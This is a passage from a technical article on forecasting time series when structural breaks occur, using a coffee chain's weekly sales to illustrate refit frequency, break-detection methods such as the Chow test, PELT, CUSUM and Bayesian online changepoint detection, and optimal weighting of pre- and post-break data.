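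The design would also make it hard to see any benefit from refitting after a break. An expanding window adds a few months of new data to several years of old data, which can leave the fit almost unchanged, as in the coffee example. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025), a study of the German market for reserve power, has the same problem. Weekly and monthly refits changed revenue only marginally, which the paper attributes to the fact that new data could make up at most a seventh of the total.

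Averaging also hides some breaks, because a break in a few hundred of the 28,298 series would hardly move the mean error. Zanotti left out the almost 0.5% of series with the most extreme errors, and these may include some of the series with the worst breaks.

### What frequent refits cost

On M5, refitting monthly instead of weekly cut computing time by about 70% for the linear and tree-based models, but by only 25% to 38% for the neural networks. The networks probably spent much of their time producing a new forecast each day, and refitting less often doesn't reduce that time. On the smaller VN1 dataset, the reduction was 60% to 75% for all the models.

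Zanotti uses these times to estimate computing costs for a retailer of roughly Walmart's size, with 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour of computing. The estimates based on M5 average about $755,000 for a year of forecasts with weekly refits, $380,000 with monthly refits and $270,000 with no refits.

Those figures are for a billion series. For the 28,298 series in the test, the slowest model, LightGBM, needed about twelve hours of computing for the whole year with weekly refits, which would cost $43 at the same price. A moderate-sized chain would therefore save little on computing by refitting less often, though it might save staff time spent checking each new version.

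Combining models costs more. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, repeated the test with averages of two to five global models. Eliminating refits reduced point accuracy by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1. It also cut the Walmart-sized retailer's average annual cost, based on M5, from about $2.25 million to $500,000. Averages of two or three models were often nearly as accurate as larger ones. Zanotti again attributes the small loss of accuracy to stable data.

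### Forecasts that keep changing

Refits can also make forecasts unstable. Suppose the forecast of coffee sales for the week before Christmas is 140 packs, changes to 115 a week later, and then changes to 135. Whoever orders the coffee has to keep revising the order, and may stop trusting the forecasts.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured how much the forecast for a given date changed each time the forecast origin moved forward by one period. It added daily M4 series to the two retail datasets. On M5, refitting monthly instead of weekly reduced these changes by about two thirds for CatBoost and by more than four fifths for the TCN.

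For other models, the refit interval hardly affected stability. XGBoost and LightGBM forecasts were already fairly steady with weekly refits, while those from NHITS and the multilayer perceptron changed a lot even without refits. Only new inputs can cause revisions when a model isn't refitted, so a chain using either of those networks would gain little stability by refitting less often.

Stability is also of little use when the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 100 packs every week remains perfectly stable after the coffee shop's weekly sales fall to 80, but it is then 20 packs too high.

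That problem affects the study's comparison with local models. On M4, the point error of automatic exponential smoothing rose from 1.61 with weekly refits to 5.45 with none, while the global linear regression's error stayed at 1.58. Zanotti concludes that learning across series makes global models more robust to infrequent refits.

A simpler explanation is that, without refits, the exponential smoothing forecasts used no new observations. Their revision score was zero, which means that the forecast for each date stayed the same all year. The global models received fresh inputs every day. The missing inputs probably account for much of the difference, so the comparison provides little evidence about how quickly a local model's parameters go out of date.

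### Evidence from data that change more

Refitting does better in some tests on other kinds of data. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026) reports tests of forecasts 96 steps ahead on eight standard datasets, covering electricity, exchange rates, road traffic and weather. Scheduled refits lowered the mean squared error of DLinear, a simple linear model, on all eight. The reduction ranged from 0.3% on electricity use to 12% on exchange rates, where it took only seven refits.

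Unlike Zanotti, Kwak and colleagues started each refit from the existing parameters and trained on only the latest 1,000 observations, so older data could not dilute the new. Their frozen model was already out of date when the test began, because a gap of 10% to 20% of each record separated its training data from the test period. This makes refitting look somewhat better than it would against a recently trained model. The datasets have no dated breaks, so the improvement could reflect slow drift, sudden breaks or both.

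In the ING study, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues followed 16 individual series, covering processor and memory use on eight machines, for about nine months. When they never refitted the models, errors stayed fairly level on most series, grew gradually for memory use on five of the machines, and jumped on some other series.

Machine 3, whose load had short, sudden changes, benefited most from monthly refits. Refitting it only when an alarm detected a change gave errors 6% higher for processor use and 19% higher for memory. On most of the other series, the two policies did about equally well.

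ING refitted on all the available data, as Zanotti did, but its records were short. The models started with eight weeks of training data, so another four weeks made up a large share of the total. Adding four weeks to three years of coffee sales would increase the data by less than 3%. An expanding window can therefore adapt quickly on a new series and very slowly on an old one, even with the same retraining interval.

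No experiment described here tests several retraining intervals in combination with several window lengths on real data with a break at a known date. The chain can run that test on its own records by repeating the rolling-origin back-test for each combination of interval and window length.

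## Finding and dating a break

A chain can refit on a schedule without knowing whether anything has changed, but to drop or discount the weeks before a break, it needs to know when the break happened. To find that date, it must choose what to watch for signs of change, and whether to search the whole record from time to time or check each week's figures as they arrive.

### What to watch

The chain can watch the model's inputs, its forecast errors or its fitted parameters.

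Changes in inputs can be detected before forecasts can be scored, but they may not make the forecasts worse. For example, a model that has learned how customers respond to price may still forecast well during an unusual run of discounts. Monitoring inputs also misses concept drift, such as when customers start responding differently to the same prices and promotions.

Forecast errors respond to anything that makes the forecasts worse. Thirteen-week errors arrive too late to be much use as a warning, so the chain should watch its one-week errors. These can understate a problem, though. When sales fall, the model that closes half of the gap to its old long-run level each week misses only half of the fall when forecasting one week ahead, but almost all of it when forecasting thirteen weeks ahead.

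It also matters whether the chain tracks squared errors or signed ones. Casini and Perron warn that forecast losses can rise just because the noise has grown, which alone is no reason to abandon the model. The average signed error moves when the level shifts but not when the noise grows. They also repeat Perron and Yamamoto's advice to keep the model frozen while testing its errors, because refitting absorbs part of a break and makes it harder to detect.

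Comparing parameters fitted to different periods can show which part of a relationship has changed, such as the effect of a discount. The comparison needs a fair amount of data after the change, and it misses a change in the noise unless the chain tests the squared errors separately. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, also notes that the usual critical values assume stable inputs, so a break in the inputs alone can cause a false alarm.

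### Searching a finished record

If the chain knows when the rival opened, it can use the Chow test. It fits the model once to all *n* weeks and then separately to the weeks on each side of the date. Splitting the record always reduces the sum of squared errors (SSE), and the test asks whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(SSE of one fit − SSE of the split fit) / *k*] ÷ [SSE of the split fit / (*n* − *m*)]

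Here *k* is the number of parameters that may change and *m* is the total number in the split model. For a plain average, *k* is 1 and *m* is 2. If weekly coffee sales average 100 packs for 90 weeks and 80 packs for ten, with the usual noise, F is 9, well above the 5% critical value of 3.9.

If the break date is unknown, the chain can calculate F for every candidate date and take the largest value, a method called the sup-F test. Because the largest of many values is often high by chance, the 5% critical value rises to about 8.7. The test also becomes unreliable when one side of the split is very short, so Hansen recommends leaving out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the record.

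That rule excludes the coffee shop's break. With 100 weeks of data, the latest candidate date is week 85, where F is only about 5.5 if the noise averages out. The true date becomes a candidate sixteen weeks after the break, when F is nearly 14. Hansen points out that these tests have little power near the end of the sample, which is the critical period for forecasting.

Hansen also describes a test by Andrews for breaks at the end of a record. In the simplest case, it compares the average error over the last ten weeks with the average over each earlier ten-week stretch. Ninety earlier weeks contain 81 such stretches, but only nine that don't overlap, so the p-value is rough.

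Critical values can also be unreliable in short records. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US GDP growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard approximation gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. A bootstrap, which simulates the test on artificial data with no break, gave 0.106. The evidence that the error variance fell in the early 1980s held up under the bootstrap.

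#### More than one break

A search for a single break can miss two breaks that offset each other. Suppose the shop sells 100 packs a week for 84 weeks, 80 a week during 15 weeks of roadworks, and 100 a week again for the last 47. If the noise averages out, the best single split reduces the squared error by only 2.1 times the noise variance, while splitting at both dates reduces it by 13.5 times.

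For each possible number of breaks, Bai and Perron's method finds the set of dates that gives the smallest squared error. It then uses tests to choose the number of breaks. Casini and Perron advise first testing for no breaks against any number up to a limit, usually five, and only then testing whether one more break helps. Starting with a test for a single break can end the search too early.

PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, chooses the dates and their number together. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe a search for the segments that minimise

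total cost = (sum of the segments' costs) + β × (number of breaks).

For a series with a changing average, a segment's cost can be its squared error divided by the noise variance. The penalty β stops the method from adding a break for every run of bad weeks. PELT works through the record from the start and stores the lowest total for the first *s* weeks:

Best(*s*) = the minimum over *t* < *s* of [Best(*t*) + cost of weeks *t*+1 to *s* + β], with Best(0) = −β.

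The *t* that gives the minimum is the date of the last break before *s*. To save time, PELT permanently discards any *t* for which Best(*t*) plus the cost of weeks *t*+1 to *s* is at least Best(*s*), because from then on a last break at *s* will do at least as well as one at *t*. This pruning doesn't change the answer. Killick and colleagues show that it makes the expected computing time proportional to the length of the record, provided breaks keep occurring as the record grows. In the worst case, where PELT can discard nothing, the time grows with the square of the length.

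With a penalty of 5 per break, PELT finds both ends of the roadworks, because the two breaks together save 13.5, more than their combined penalty of 10. Binary segmentation, a faster method that adds one break at a time, stops without finding either, because its best first split saves only 2.1.

The penalty matters as much as the algorithm. A common one, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), sets β to the number of parameters each break adds times the logarithm of *n*. For the permanent fall in coffee sales, the saving after ten weeks is 9. If the chain counts only the new level as a parameter, β is 4.6 and PELT finds the break. If it also counts the date, β is 9.2 and PELT just misses it. The lower penalty is well below the 8.7 the sup-F test requires, so it will produce many more false breaks.

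#### Models with many predictors

These methods fit the model to many candidate segments, which is slow when the model has a hundred predictors. In *Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting*, Arpino and Venkataramanan (2026) avoid most of that work with a method called Weighted ERM. Its weights are used to find the break and are separate from any weights the chain later uses for forecasting.

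To date a single break, the method fits two regressions to the whole record, one for the regime before the break and one for the regime after it. In each regression, an observation's weight is the prior probability that it belongs to that regime. If the break is equally likely at every date, the "before" weights fall linearly from 1 to 0 over the record, and the "after" weights rise linearly from 0 to 1. The method then keeps both fits fixed and finds the date where switching from the first to the second gives the smallest total error.

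This version has difficulty with a recent break. For the coffee shop's 100 weeks, the "before" average is 99.8 packs, and the "after" average is still 96.2 because most of its weight falls on weeks before the break. Any week below 98 packs then counts as evidence for the new regime, including nearly half of the weeks at the old level. If the chain assumes that the break came in the last twenty weeks, the "after" average drops to 85.2 and the dividing line to about 92. Unlike many competing methods, this one can use such prior knowledge.

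Arpino and Venkataramanan simulated regressions with 200 predictors, two breaks far from either end of the data, and noise with occasional extreme values. Weighted ERM dated the breaks almost perfectly once there were at least five observations per predictor, and it compared well with four other recent methods. But the reported dating errors exclude runs in which a method found no break, which makes methods that miss breaks look more accurate than they are.

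The results on real data were less settled. Arpino and Venkataramanan applied the method to a model of US industrial production with 114 predictors and 773 months of data. The basic version found no breaks, but a version that favours models with few active predictors found two, in September 1980 and June 2009. McScan, another method, had placed breaks in February 1974, May 2010 and May 2019. Weighted ERM can be run only once all the data have been collected, and its theory does not yet cover predictors that depend on their own past, as most economic series do.

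### Checking each week as it arrives

The CUSUM method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence until they amount to an alarm. To watch for a fall in coffee sales, the chain updates a running sum *S* every week:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + 100 − this week's sales − 10).

The 100 is the expected level of sales. The 10 is an allowance, usually set at half the shift the chain wants to detect, so the sum drifts down while sales are normal and up after a fall of 20 packs. The chain raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold, here 80 packs. In this example, sales fall to a new average of 80 packs after week 4.

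| Week | Sales | Added to the sum | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | −28 | 0 |
| 2 | 84 | +6 | 6 |
| 3 | 109 | −19 | 0 |
| 4 | 91 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 66 | +24 | 24 |
| 6 | 103 | −13 | 11 |
| 7 | 58 | +32 | 43 |
| 8 | 85 | +5 | 48 |
| 9 | 99 | −9 | 39 |
| 10 | 51 | +39 | 78 |
| 11 | 91 | −1 | 77 |
| 12 | 72 | +18 | 95 |

The alarm comes in week 12, after eight weeks at the new level. The last week in which the sum was zero is the estimated date of the break, and here the estimate is correct.

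A threshold of 60 would have raised the alarm in week 10, but it would also cause more false alarms. The next table gives approximate figures for independent, normally distributed noise. The delays assume that the sum starts at zero.

| Threshold | Average weeks to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average delay after a 20-pack fall | Average delay after a 5-pack fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
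| 60 packs | 118 | 35% | 6 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 80 packs | 336 | 13% | 8 weeks | 77 weeks |
| 100 packs | 930 | 5% | 10 weeks | 141 weeks |

At one false alarm per series every 336 weeks, a chain that monitors a thousand series would get about three a week. Watching for rises as well would double that.

These figures also assume that the chain knows the true average. If it estimates the average from a year of sales, the standard error is 2.8 packs. An estimate that is too high by that much cuts the average time to a false alarm from 336 weeks to about 140. Errors that are correlated from week to week also cause more false alarms, which is another reason to monitor one-week errors rather than the overlapping thirteen-week ones.

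#### Letting the window adjust

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither an expected level nor a shift size. It keeps a window of recent observations, adds each new one, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at every possible split. It drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

√[ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*M*)], where 1/*M* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁.

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the lengths of the two parts, *n* is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The formula applies to data scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

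This rule assumes very little about the noise, so it detects changes slowly. If weekly coffee sales can range from 0 to 200 packs and δ is 0.05, ADWIN needs about 1,200 weeks of data on each side of a 20-pack change to detect it reliably. Practical versions use the observed variance and need far less data, but the method still suits server readings taken every minute better than weekly sales.

#### Keeping several dates in play

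Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible answer to the question of how long ago the last break happened. They call this time the run length, *r*. The chain must first choose a hazard, *h*, which is the chance of a break in any week. When new sales arrive, it updates the probabilities:

- new probability of *r* + 1 ∝ old probability of *r* × likelihood of the new sales given the last *r* weeks × (1 − *h*)
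- new probability of 0 ∝ the sum over all *r* of (old probability of *r* × the same likelihood × *h*)

It then rescales the results to add up to one. A week with 58 packs is about five times as likely at a level of 80 as at a level of 100, so a few such weeks shift the probability from long runs to short ones.

With a constant hazard, the updated probability of a run length of zero is exactly *h* whatever the data. An alarm based on that probability would never go off, so the chain should monitor the total probability of all short runs, such as those under ten weeks.

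Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, daily returns on the Dow Jones index and dates of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps, but Adams and MacKay didn't measure delays or false alarms. The method is attractive to forecasters mainly because it can average its forecasts over all possible break dates without picking one.

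### Why small, recent breaks are hard to date

For a single series whose average changes, Hansen gives a formula for an approximate 95% interval for the break date, which extends 11/λ² periods either side of the estimate. If coffee sales fall by 20 packs, λ is 1 and the interval extends 11 weeks each way. If they fall by 5 packs, λ is 0.25 and the interval extends 176 weeks each way, which is longer than most shops' records.

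Even these intervals are too narrow when the break is small. An alternative by Elliott and Müller covers the true date more reliably but can be very wide. Hansen estimated that the break in the GDP model, if there was one, came in the last quarter of 1980. The standard 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's ran from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimated date.

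Ten weeks after a break, old data do more harm than good if the fall exceeds about 7 packs. Apart from noise, F is only 1 for a fall of that size and reaches 8.7, the critical value for an unknown break date, only when the fall is almost 20 packs. A test will therefore often miss a break between those sizes, even though the old data are already doing harm.

Knowing the date from another source narrows this gap. If the chain knows when the rival opened, F needs to reach only 3.9, which takes a fall of about 13 packs. A record of openings, refurbishments and roadworks can therefore help more than a better algorithm.

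### What a panel adds

Pooling many series can reveal a break date that no single series could. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, studies a break that occurs at the same time across a panel, though its size and direction may differ between series. For each candidate date, the method splits every series at that date and sums the squared errors around each series' averages before and after the split. The estimate is the date with the smallest total across the panel. Because the errors are squared, a rise in one series doesn't cancel a fall in another.

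Bai proves that, as the number of series grows, the chance of finding the break's exact date approaches 100%, even with one observation after the break. One bad week in one shop could easily be noise, but if a hundred shops each sell about 20 fewer packs than usual in the same week, the average fall has a standard error of only about 2 packs.

Bai also simulated panels of 100 periods with a break in the middle. The breaks were small, at most one standard deviation of the noise in either direction. These are the results for the 95% intervals with normal noise:

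| Series in the panel | Intervals containing the true date | Median length in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 39 |
| 5 | 89% | 13 |
| 10 | 93% | 7 |
| 20 | 98% | 5 |

Using data from a hundred coffee shops instead of one narrows the interval around the estimated date of a 5-pack fall from 176 weeks either side to about two weeks.

However, Bai's method assumes that a lasting break has happened and estimates only its date. It would give an equally precise date for a temporary drop, such as when heavy snow lowers sales across the chain for a week.

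#### Which series changed

The method works even if some series don't break, but a common date doesn't show which ones did. *A new test for common breaks* makes the same point about panel tests for a break. Bai suggests running a Chow test on each series at the common date, with the ordinary critical values. At the 5% level, a thousand unchanged series would produce about fifty false positives.

Estimating a break date for each series and averaging the results is a poor substitute, because series without a break can produce any date and would pull the average away from the true date.

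#### Breaks at different times

Okui and Wang (2018), in *Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models*, explain that pooling series with different break dates makes each break look smaller and harder to detect, which leads to wrong estimates of the model's coefficients. For example, if a rival opens across the road from one shop in a hundred and that shop loses 20 packs a week while the others are unaffected, average weekly sales per shop fall by only 0.2 packs.

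Their method sorts the series into groups while it looks for breaks. Series in the same group share their break dates and coefficients, but the number, timing and size of the breaks can differ between groups. The chain might find that its city-centre shops changed in March and its suburban shops in June, without defining those groups beforehand. The other shops' data still add little evidence about a break that affects only one shop.

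#### Shocks that hit every series

Bai assumes the noise is independent across series, though weak correlation does little harm. Retail sales often move together because of weather, holidays and paydays. If the noise in any two shops has a correlation of 0.25, a hundred shops give about as much information about a chain-wide fall as four independent ones. Casini and Perron report that, in a related model with trends and strong common shocks, the date estimate from a panel improves no faster with more data than the estimate from a single series.

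Westerlund (2019), in *Common breaks in means for cross-correlated fixed-T panel data*, deals with this by estimating the common movements, removing them, and applying an existing break estimator to what is left. This restores the benefit of adding more series. But if a break affects the shops in the same proportions as the usual shocks do, removing the shocks will probably remove much of the break too.

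## Weighting observations before and after a break

Once the chain has a date for the break, it has to decide how much weight to give the older data. At one extreme, it can average all 100 weeks of coffee sales equally. At the other, it can average only the ten weeks since the rival opened. It can also choose a middle option and keep the older weeks but give each one less weight than a new week.

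### The best weights for one known break

Pesaran and colleagues work out how much less weight old weeks should get by finding the weights, summing to one, that minimise the MSFE of next week's forecast. In units of the noise variance, σ², the squared bias is λ² × (total weight on old weeks)² and the estimation variance is the sum of all squared weights.

Whatever total weight the old weeks get, the sum of squares is smallest when they share it equally. The same goes for the new weeks, so the problem comes down to two numbers, *w*(old) and *w*(new). Now move a tiny amount of weight from a new week to an old one. The sum of squares falls in proportion to *w*(new) − *w*(old), while the squared bias rises in proportion to λ²*T*_b × *w*(old), where *T*_b is the number of old weeks. At the best weights these two effects cancel, so *w*(new) is 1 + *T*_bλ² times *w*(old). Making the weights add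 up to one gives

- *w*(old) = (1/*T*) / (1 + *T*_b(1 − *b*)λ²)
- *w*(new) = (1 + *T*_bλ²) × *w*(old)

where *T* is the total number of weeks and *b* = *T*_b/*T* is the share that came before the break. With these weights, the scaled MSFE (MSFE/σ²) is exactly 1 + *w*(new).

For the coffee shop, *T* is 100 and *b* is 0.9. The table compares the optimal weights with the two simple averages.

| Fall in level | Weight on each old week | Weight on each new week | MSFE/σ², optimal weights | Last 10 weeks only | All 100 weeks equally |
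|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 packs (λ = 0.25) | 0.0064 | 0.042 | 1.042 | 1.10 | 1.061 |
| 10 packs (λ = 0.5) | 0.0031 | 0.072 | 1.072 | 1.10 | 1.2125 |
| 20 packs (λ = 1) | 0.0010 | 0.091 | 1.091 | 1.10 | 1.82 |

The whole old record counts for as much as 1/(λ² + 1/*T*_b) new weeks. After a 20-pack fall, the 90 old weeks together count for about as much as one new week. After a 10-pack fall they count for about four, and after a 5-pack fall for about fourteen. A longer old record would hardly raise these figures, because more data reduce the noise in the old average but not its bias. The old record helps most soon after a break, when there are few new weeks.

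### How much there is to gain

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, point out that the optimal forecast is also a blend of two simple ones, the average of all the weeks and the post-break average. The average of all the weeks gets a share of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is a standardised break size, and the post-break average gets the rest. For a plain average, ζ is *T*_b(1 − *b*)λ².

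The same quantity, ζ, determines which simple forecast is better. Equal weights have a squared bias of *b*²λ² and a variance of 1/*T*, while the post-break average has no bias and a variance of 1/(*T* − *T*_b). Equal weights therefore give the better forecast when λ² is below 1/(*T*_b(1 − *b*)), or equivalently when ζ is below 1. For the coffee shop, this means a fall of less than 6.7 packs.

At exactly 6.7 packs, the optimal forecast is an equal blend of the two simple averages. Its scaled MSFE is 1.055, against 1.10 for either average alone. This 4% reduction is the most that optimal weighting can gain here over correctly choosing whether to keep or drop the old data. Optimal weighting helps more by protecting against a wrong choice, since keeping all the weeks at full weight after a 20-pack fall raises the MSFE by 67%.

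These formulas assume that the chain knows the size of the break. But if it knew that sales had fallen by exactly 20 packs, it could subtract 20 from every old week and average all 100 weeks, for an MSFE of 1.01. If it estimated the fall from the shop's own data and subtracted that, it would get the post-break average again. So the weights make most sense when the chain knows the size of the break roughly, but not well enough to correct the old data directly. When it has good outside evidence, such as the losses at other shops where the same rival opened, a direct correction may do better.

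Underestimating the fall in sales can be worse than overestimating it. If sales fell by 20 packs but the chain uses the weights for a 10-pack fall, the MSFE is 1.13, which is worse than if it had dropped the old data. If sales fell by 10 packs and it uses the weights for 20, the MSFE is 1.085, which is still better than dropping the old data. Errors of this kind are common, since the estimated fall has a standard error of 6.7 packs ten weeks after the break, so a cautious forecaster should lean towards the larger estimate.

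#### Models with predictors

When the forecast comes from a regression, Pesaran and colleagues replace λ with φ, which measures how much the break changes the forecast at next week's values of the predictors. The weights therefore depend on those values. If only the effect of discounts has changed and the shop plans no discount next week, the break hardly affects the forecast, and the old data should get nearly full weight. If it plans a 30% discount, they should get much less. The exact formulas for several predictors require long samples and don't cover models that use past sales as inputs. Pesaran and colleagues report, however, that the weights also worked well in simulations of such models.

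In *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) had already extended Pesaran and Timmermann's work on estimation windows by assigning one weight to each regime. They also described a version that chooses the weights by cross-validation, testing candidate weights on observations held out of the fit.

In *Forecasting under Structural Breaks Using Improved Weighted Estimation*, Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022) develop a similar approach that gives every post-break observation a weight of 1 and every older one a weight of γ. To choose γ, they leave out each post-break observation in turn, predict it from the others, and keep the value of γ with the smallest average squared error. This method requires a date for the break but no estimate of its size.

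In their simulations, with 100 observations and five or ten predictors, this method beat using post-break data alone. It helped most when the break was small or moderate and when there were more predictors, which make coefficients estimated from a short sample very imprecise. But every simulated series had at least 20 observations after the break, while the coffee shop has only ten weeks to test on, so its choice of γ would depend heavily on chance.

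### When older data deserve more weight

With more than one break, the most recent regime does not always get the largest weights. Suppose a shop sold 70 packs of coffee a week for 30 weeks, 110 for the next 30 and 80 for the last 40. This adapts an example from Pesaran and colleagues, in which the breaks come 30% and 60% of the way through the record (*b*₁ = 0.3, *b*₂ = 0.6) and the two earlier levels are 0.5 standard deviations below and 1.5 above the current one (φ₁ = −0.5, φ₂ = 1.5).

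| Weeks | Average sales | Optimal weight on each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 70 | 0.0136 |
| 31–60 | 110 | 0.0046 |
| 61–100 | 80 | 0.0113 |

The oldest weeks get the most weight. The 110-pack weeks pull the forecast up, and extra weight on the 70-pack weeks pulls it back down. The scaled MSFE is 1.011, against 1.025 for the last 40 weeks alone and 1.10 for equal weights. The gain is small and the calculation is risky, because the biases cancel only if the chain's estimates of the levels are about right. The weights can also be negative. If sales had gone from 120 to 100 to 80 over the same periods, each of the oldest weeks would get a weight of −0.004.

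The 15 weeks of roadworks are a more practical case. Sales before the roadworks were at the same level as in the 47 weeks since, so the oldest weeks get the same weight as the latest ones, which is sixteen times the weight of the roadworks weeks. Using only the data since the road reopened would give an MSFE of 1.021 instead of 1.008.

Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, applied this idea to American recessions. In one version of their method, an observation's weight shrinks with age and also depends on whether the economy was in recession at the time. They set the strength of both effects to the values that would have given the best past forecasts. Giving past recessions more weight made forecasts of US industrial production more accurate during the 2008–2009 recession, with similar improvements during the COVID-19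 recession. A forecaster using this method in real time has to know that a recession has begun, which the official US dating committee usually announces months late.

#### When only the noise changes

If a break changes the noise but not the level, old data add no bias, and the best weights are inversely proportional to each regime's noise variance. When bulk buying by cafés doubles the standard deviation, each old week should count four times as much as a new one.

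Getting this ratio right matters little here. With 90 old weeks and ten new ones, optimal and equal weights both give an MSFE within 0.4% of the new noise variance. Dropping the old weeks raises the MSFE to 10% above that variance, so a chain that mistook the rise in noise for a shift in level and dropped them would forecast less accurately.

Economists faced an extreme version of this problem during the pandemic. US payroll employment fell by roughly 15% between March and April 2020, almost 16 times the largest monthly fall before then. A few such months, if given full weight, can distort the coefficients of a model fitted to decades of data.

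Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, studied a standard macroeconomic model in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the others. They treated the pandemic as a temporary but persistent increase in the size of the shocks to every variable. This reduces the influence of the extreme months on the estimated coefficients. A month in which shocks have ten times their usual standard deviation gets a hundredth of the weight of a normal month.

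Schorfheide and Song recommended a simpler treatment, leaving out March to June 2020. According to the paper *Pandemic Priors*, they did so because forecasts made after the extreme period were about as good as those from before the pandemic. *Pandemic Priors* instead gives each extreme month its own adjustment term and lets the forecaster choose how much of that month's movement the term absorbs. If the term absorbs all of it, the result is the same as dropping the month. In the paper's empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information in those months.

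Lenza and Primiceri accept that dropping the months may be good enough for estimating the coefficients, but they object to dropping them for forecasting because that may understate how uncertain the future is. The coffee chain faces the same choice after weeks of panic buying. It can drop those weeks when it estimates the normal level of sales, but they are its only evidence of how variable sales can become.

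### When the date is uncertain

In practice the chain has to estimate the date of the break, its size, or both. Pesaran and colleagues find that an error in the date generally matters more than an error in the size, because in long samples it affects the optimal weights much more. If the chain dates the rival's arrival five weeks too late and averages five weeks, its MSFE is 1.20. If it dates the arrival five weeks too early and averages fifteen, the MSFE is 1.18.

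Pesaran and Timmermann kept the weights equal and asked how far back the window should reach. With *m* weeks since the break, their best window has

*m* / (1 − 1/(2λ²*m*))

weeks, or the whole record if that is shorter or the break is too small for the formula to apply. After ten weeks, the best window is 10 or 11 weeks for a 20-pack fall, 12 or 13 for a 10-pack fall, and 50 for a 5-pack fall. The scaled MSFEs are about 1.10, 1.09 and 1.06, always above those of the optimal weights. The window also changes abruptly with the estimated size of the break, which the chain knows only poorly.

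They suggested two ways to avoid the formula. One is to choose the window that would have forecast best in the recent past. The other is to average the forecasts from many windows of different lengths. Every window contains the latest weeks and only the longest contain the oldest, so averaging gives older observations gradually less weight.

#### Robust weights

Pesaran and colleagues reach nearly the same place from another direction. Suppose the break could have come at any date with equal probability. For a long record, the optimal weights at each possible date are close to zero before it and equal after it. Averaging these weights over all the dates gives week *t* of *T* a weight proportional to

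−log(1 − *t*/*T*).

This expression is infinite for the latest week, so the chain gives that week the same weight as the week before it, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. With 100 weeks, the latest week gets 0.045, week 90 gets 0.023 and week 50 gets 0.007. The formula doesn't use the date or size of the break, so the chain doesn't have to estimate either.

If the chain has some idea of when the break happened, it can average over a shorter range of dates. The weights are then zero before the range, rise within it and stay level after it. The chain could take the range from a break test's confidence interval or from what it knows about when local competitors opened.

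Pesaran and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 simulated series, each of 100 observations, with a fall in level before the last ten. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by the MSFE of equal weights, with the falls converted to packs of coffee.

| Method | 10-pack fall | 20-pack fall | 40-pack fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, true date and size | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Optimal weights, estimated date and size | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
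| Post-break data only, estimated date | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Robust weights, break in the last quarter | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| Robust weights, break at any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |

When the break is large enough to date accurately, estimating it works almost as well as knowing it. For the 10-pack fall, estimating the break works worse than ignoring it, and both kinds of robust weights do better. The general robust weights adapt too slowly to large breaks because they still put two thirds of their total weight on the 90 weeks before the break.

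Knowing that the break came within the last 25 weeks improves the forecasts considerably. For the two smaller falls, the restricted weights, which use this knowledge, come close to the ideal even without an exact date. If there was no break, they are less accurate than the alternatives, with a scaled MSFE of 1.07, against 1.02 for the general robust weights and 1.01 for equal weights. A chain should use them only when it has reason to think that something changed recently.

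### When the level drifts

If the level moves a little every week, there is no date to find. Pesaran and colleagues show that exponential weights are then close to optimal in long records, provided the level follows a random walk, moving by an unpredictable step each week. Each week counts γ times as much as the next, where

γ = 1 + δ²/2 − δ√(1 + δ²/4)

and δ is the standard deviation of the weekly step divided by that of the noise. With noise of 20 packs and steps of about 1 pack, γ is 0.95. With steps of 2 packs, it is 0.90 and the memory is about half as long.

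These weights suit a level that drifts up and down, but if the level declines steadily, the model also needs a trend. For example, if coffee sales fall by a quarter of a pack every week as the neighbourhood ages, a forecast with γ at 0.95 is in effect based on the level 20 weeks earlier, so it is 5 packs too high.

The chain also has to estimate the discount rate. In simulations with 100 observations and drift that made 0.95 the right value, exponential weights with an estimated rate lowered the MSFE by 2.6% relative to equal weights. The robust weights lowered it by 4.7%, close to the 5.1% possible with the true rate. Estimating discrete breaks and keeping only the data after the last one raised the MSFE by 7.6%. When the level moved faster, exponential weights did best because the right rate was easier to estimate.

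#### Learning the discount rate from past errors

*Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) proposes a way to choose the discount rate without deciding what kind of change is under way. The forecaster works out what each of a range of discount rates or window lengths would have forecast at every date in a past test period, and uses the one with the lowest average squared error.

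They prove that in long samples this choice forecasts about as well as the best fixed rate of the same type, whether the level is constant, drifts, follows a trend or has shifted recently. They also report that it performed well on 97 US macroeconomic series.

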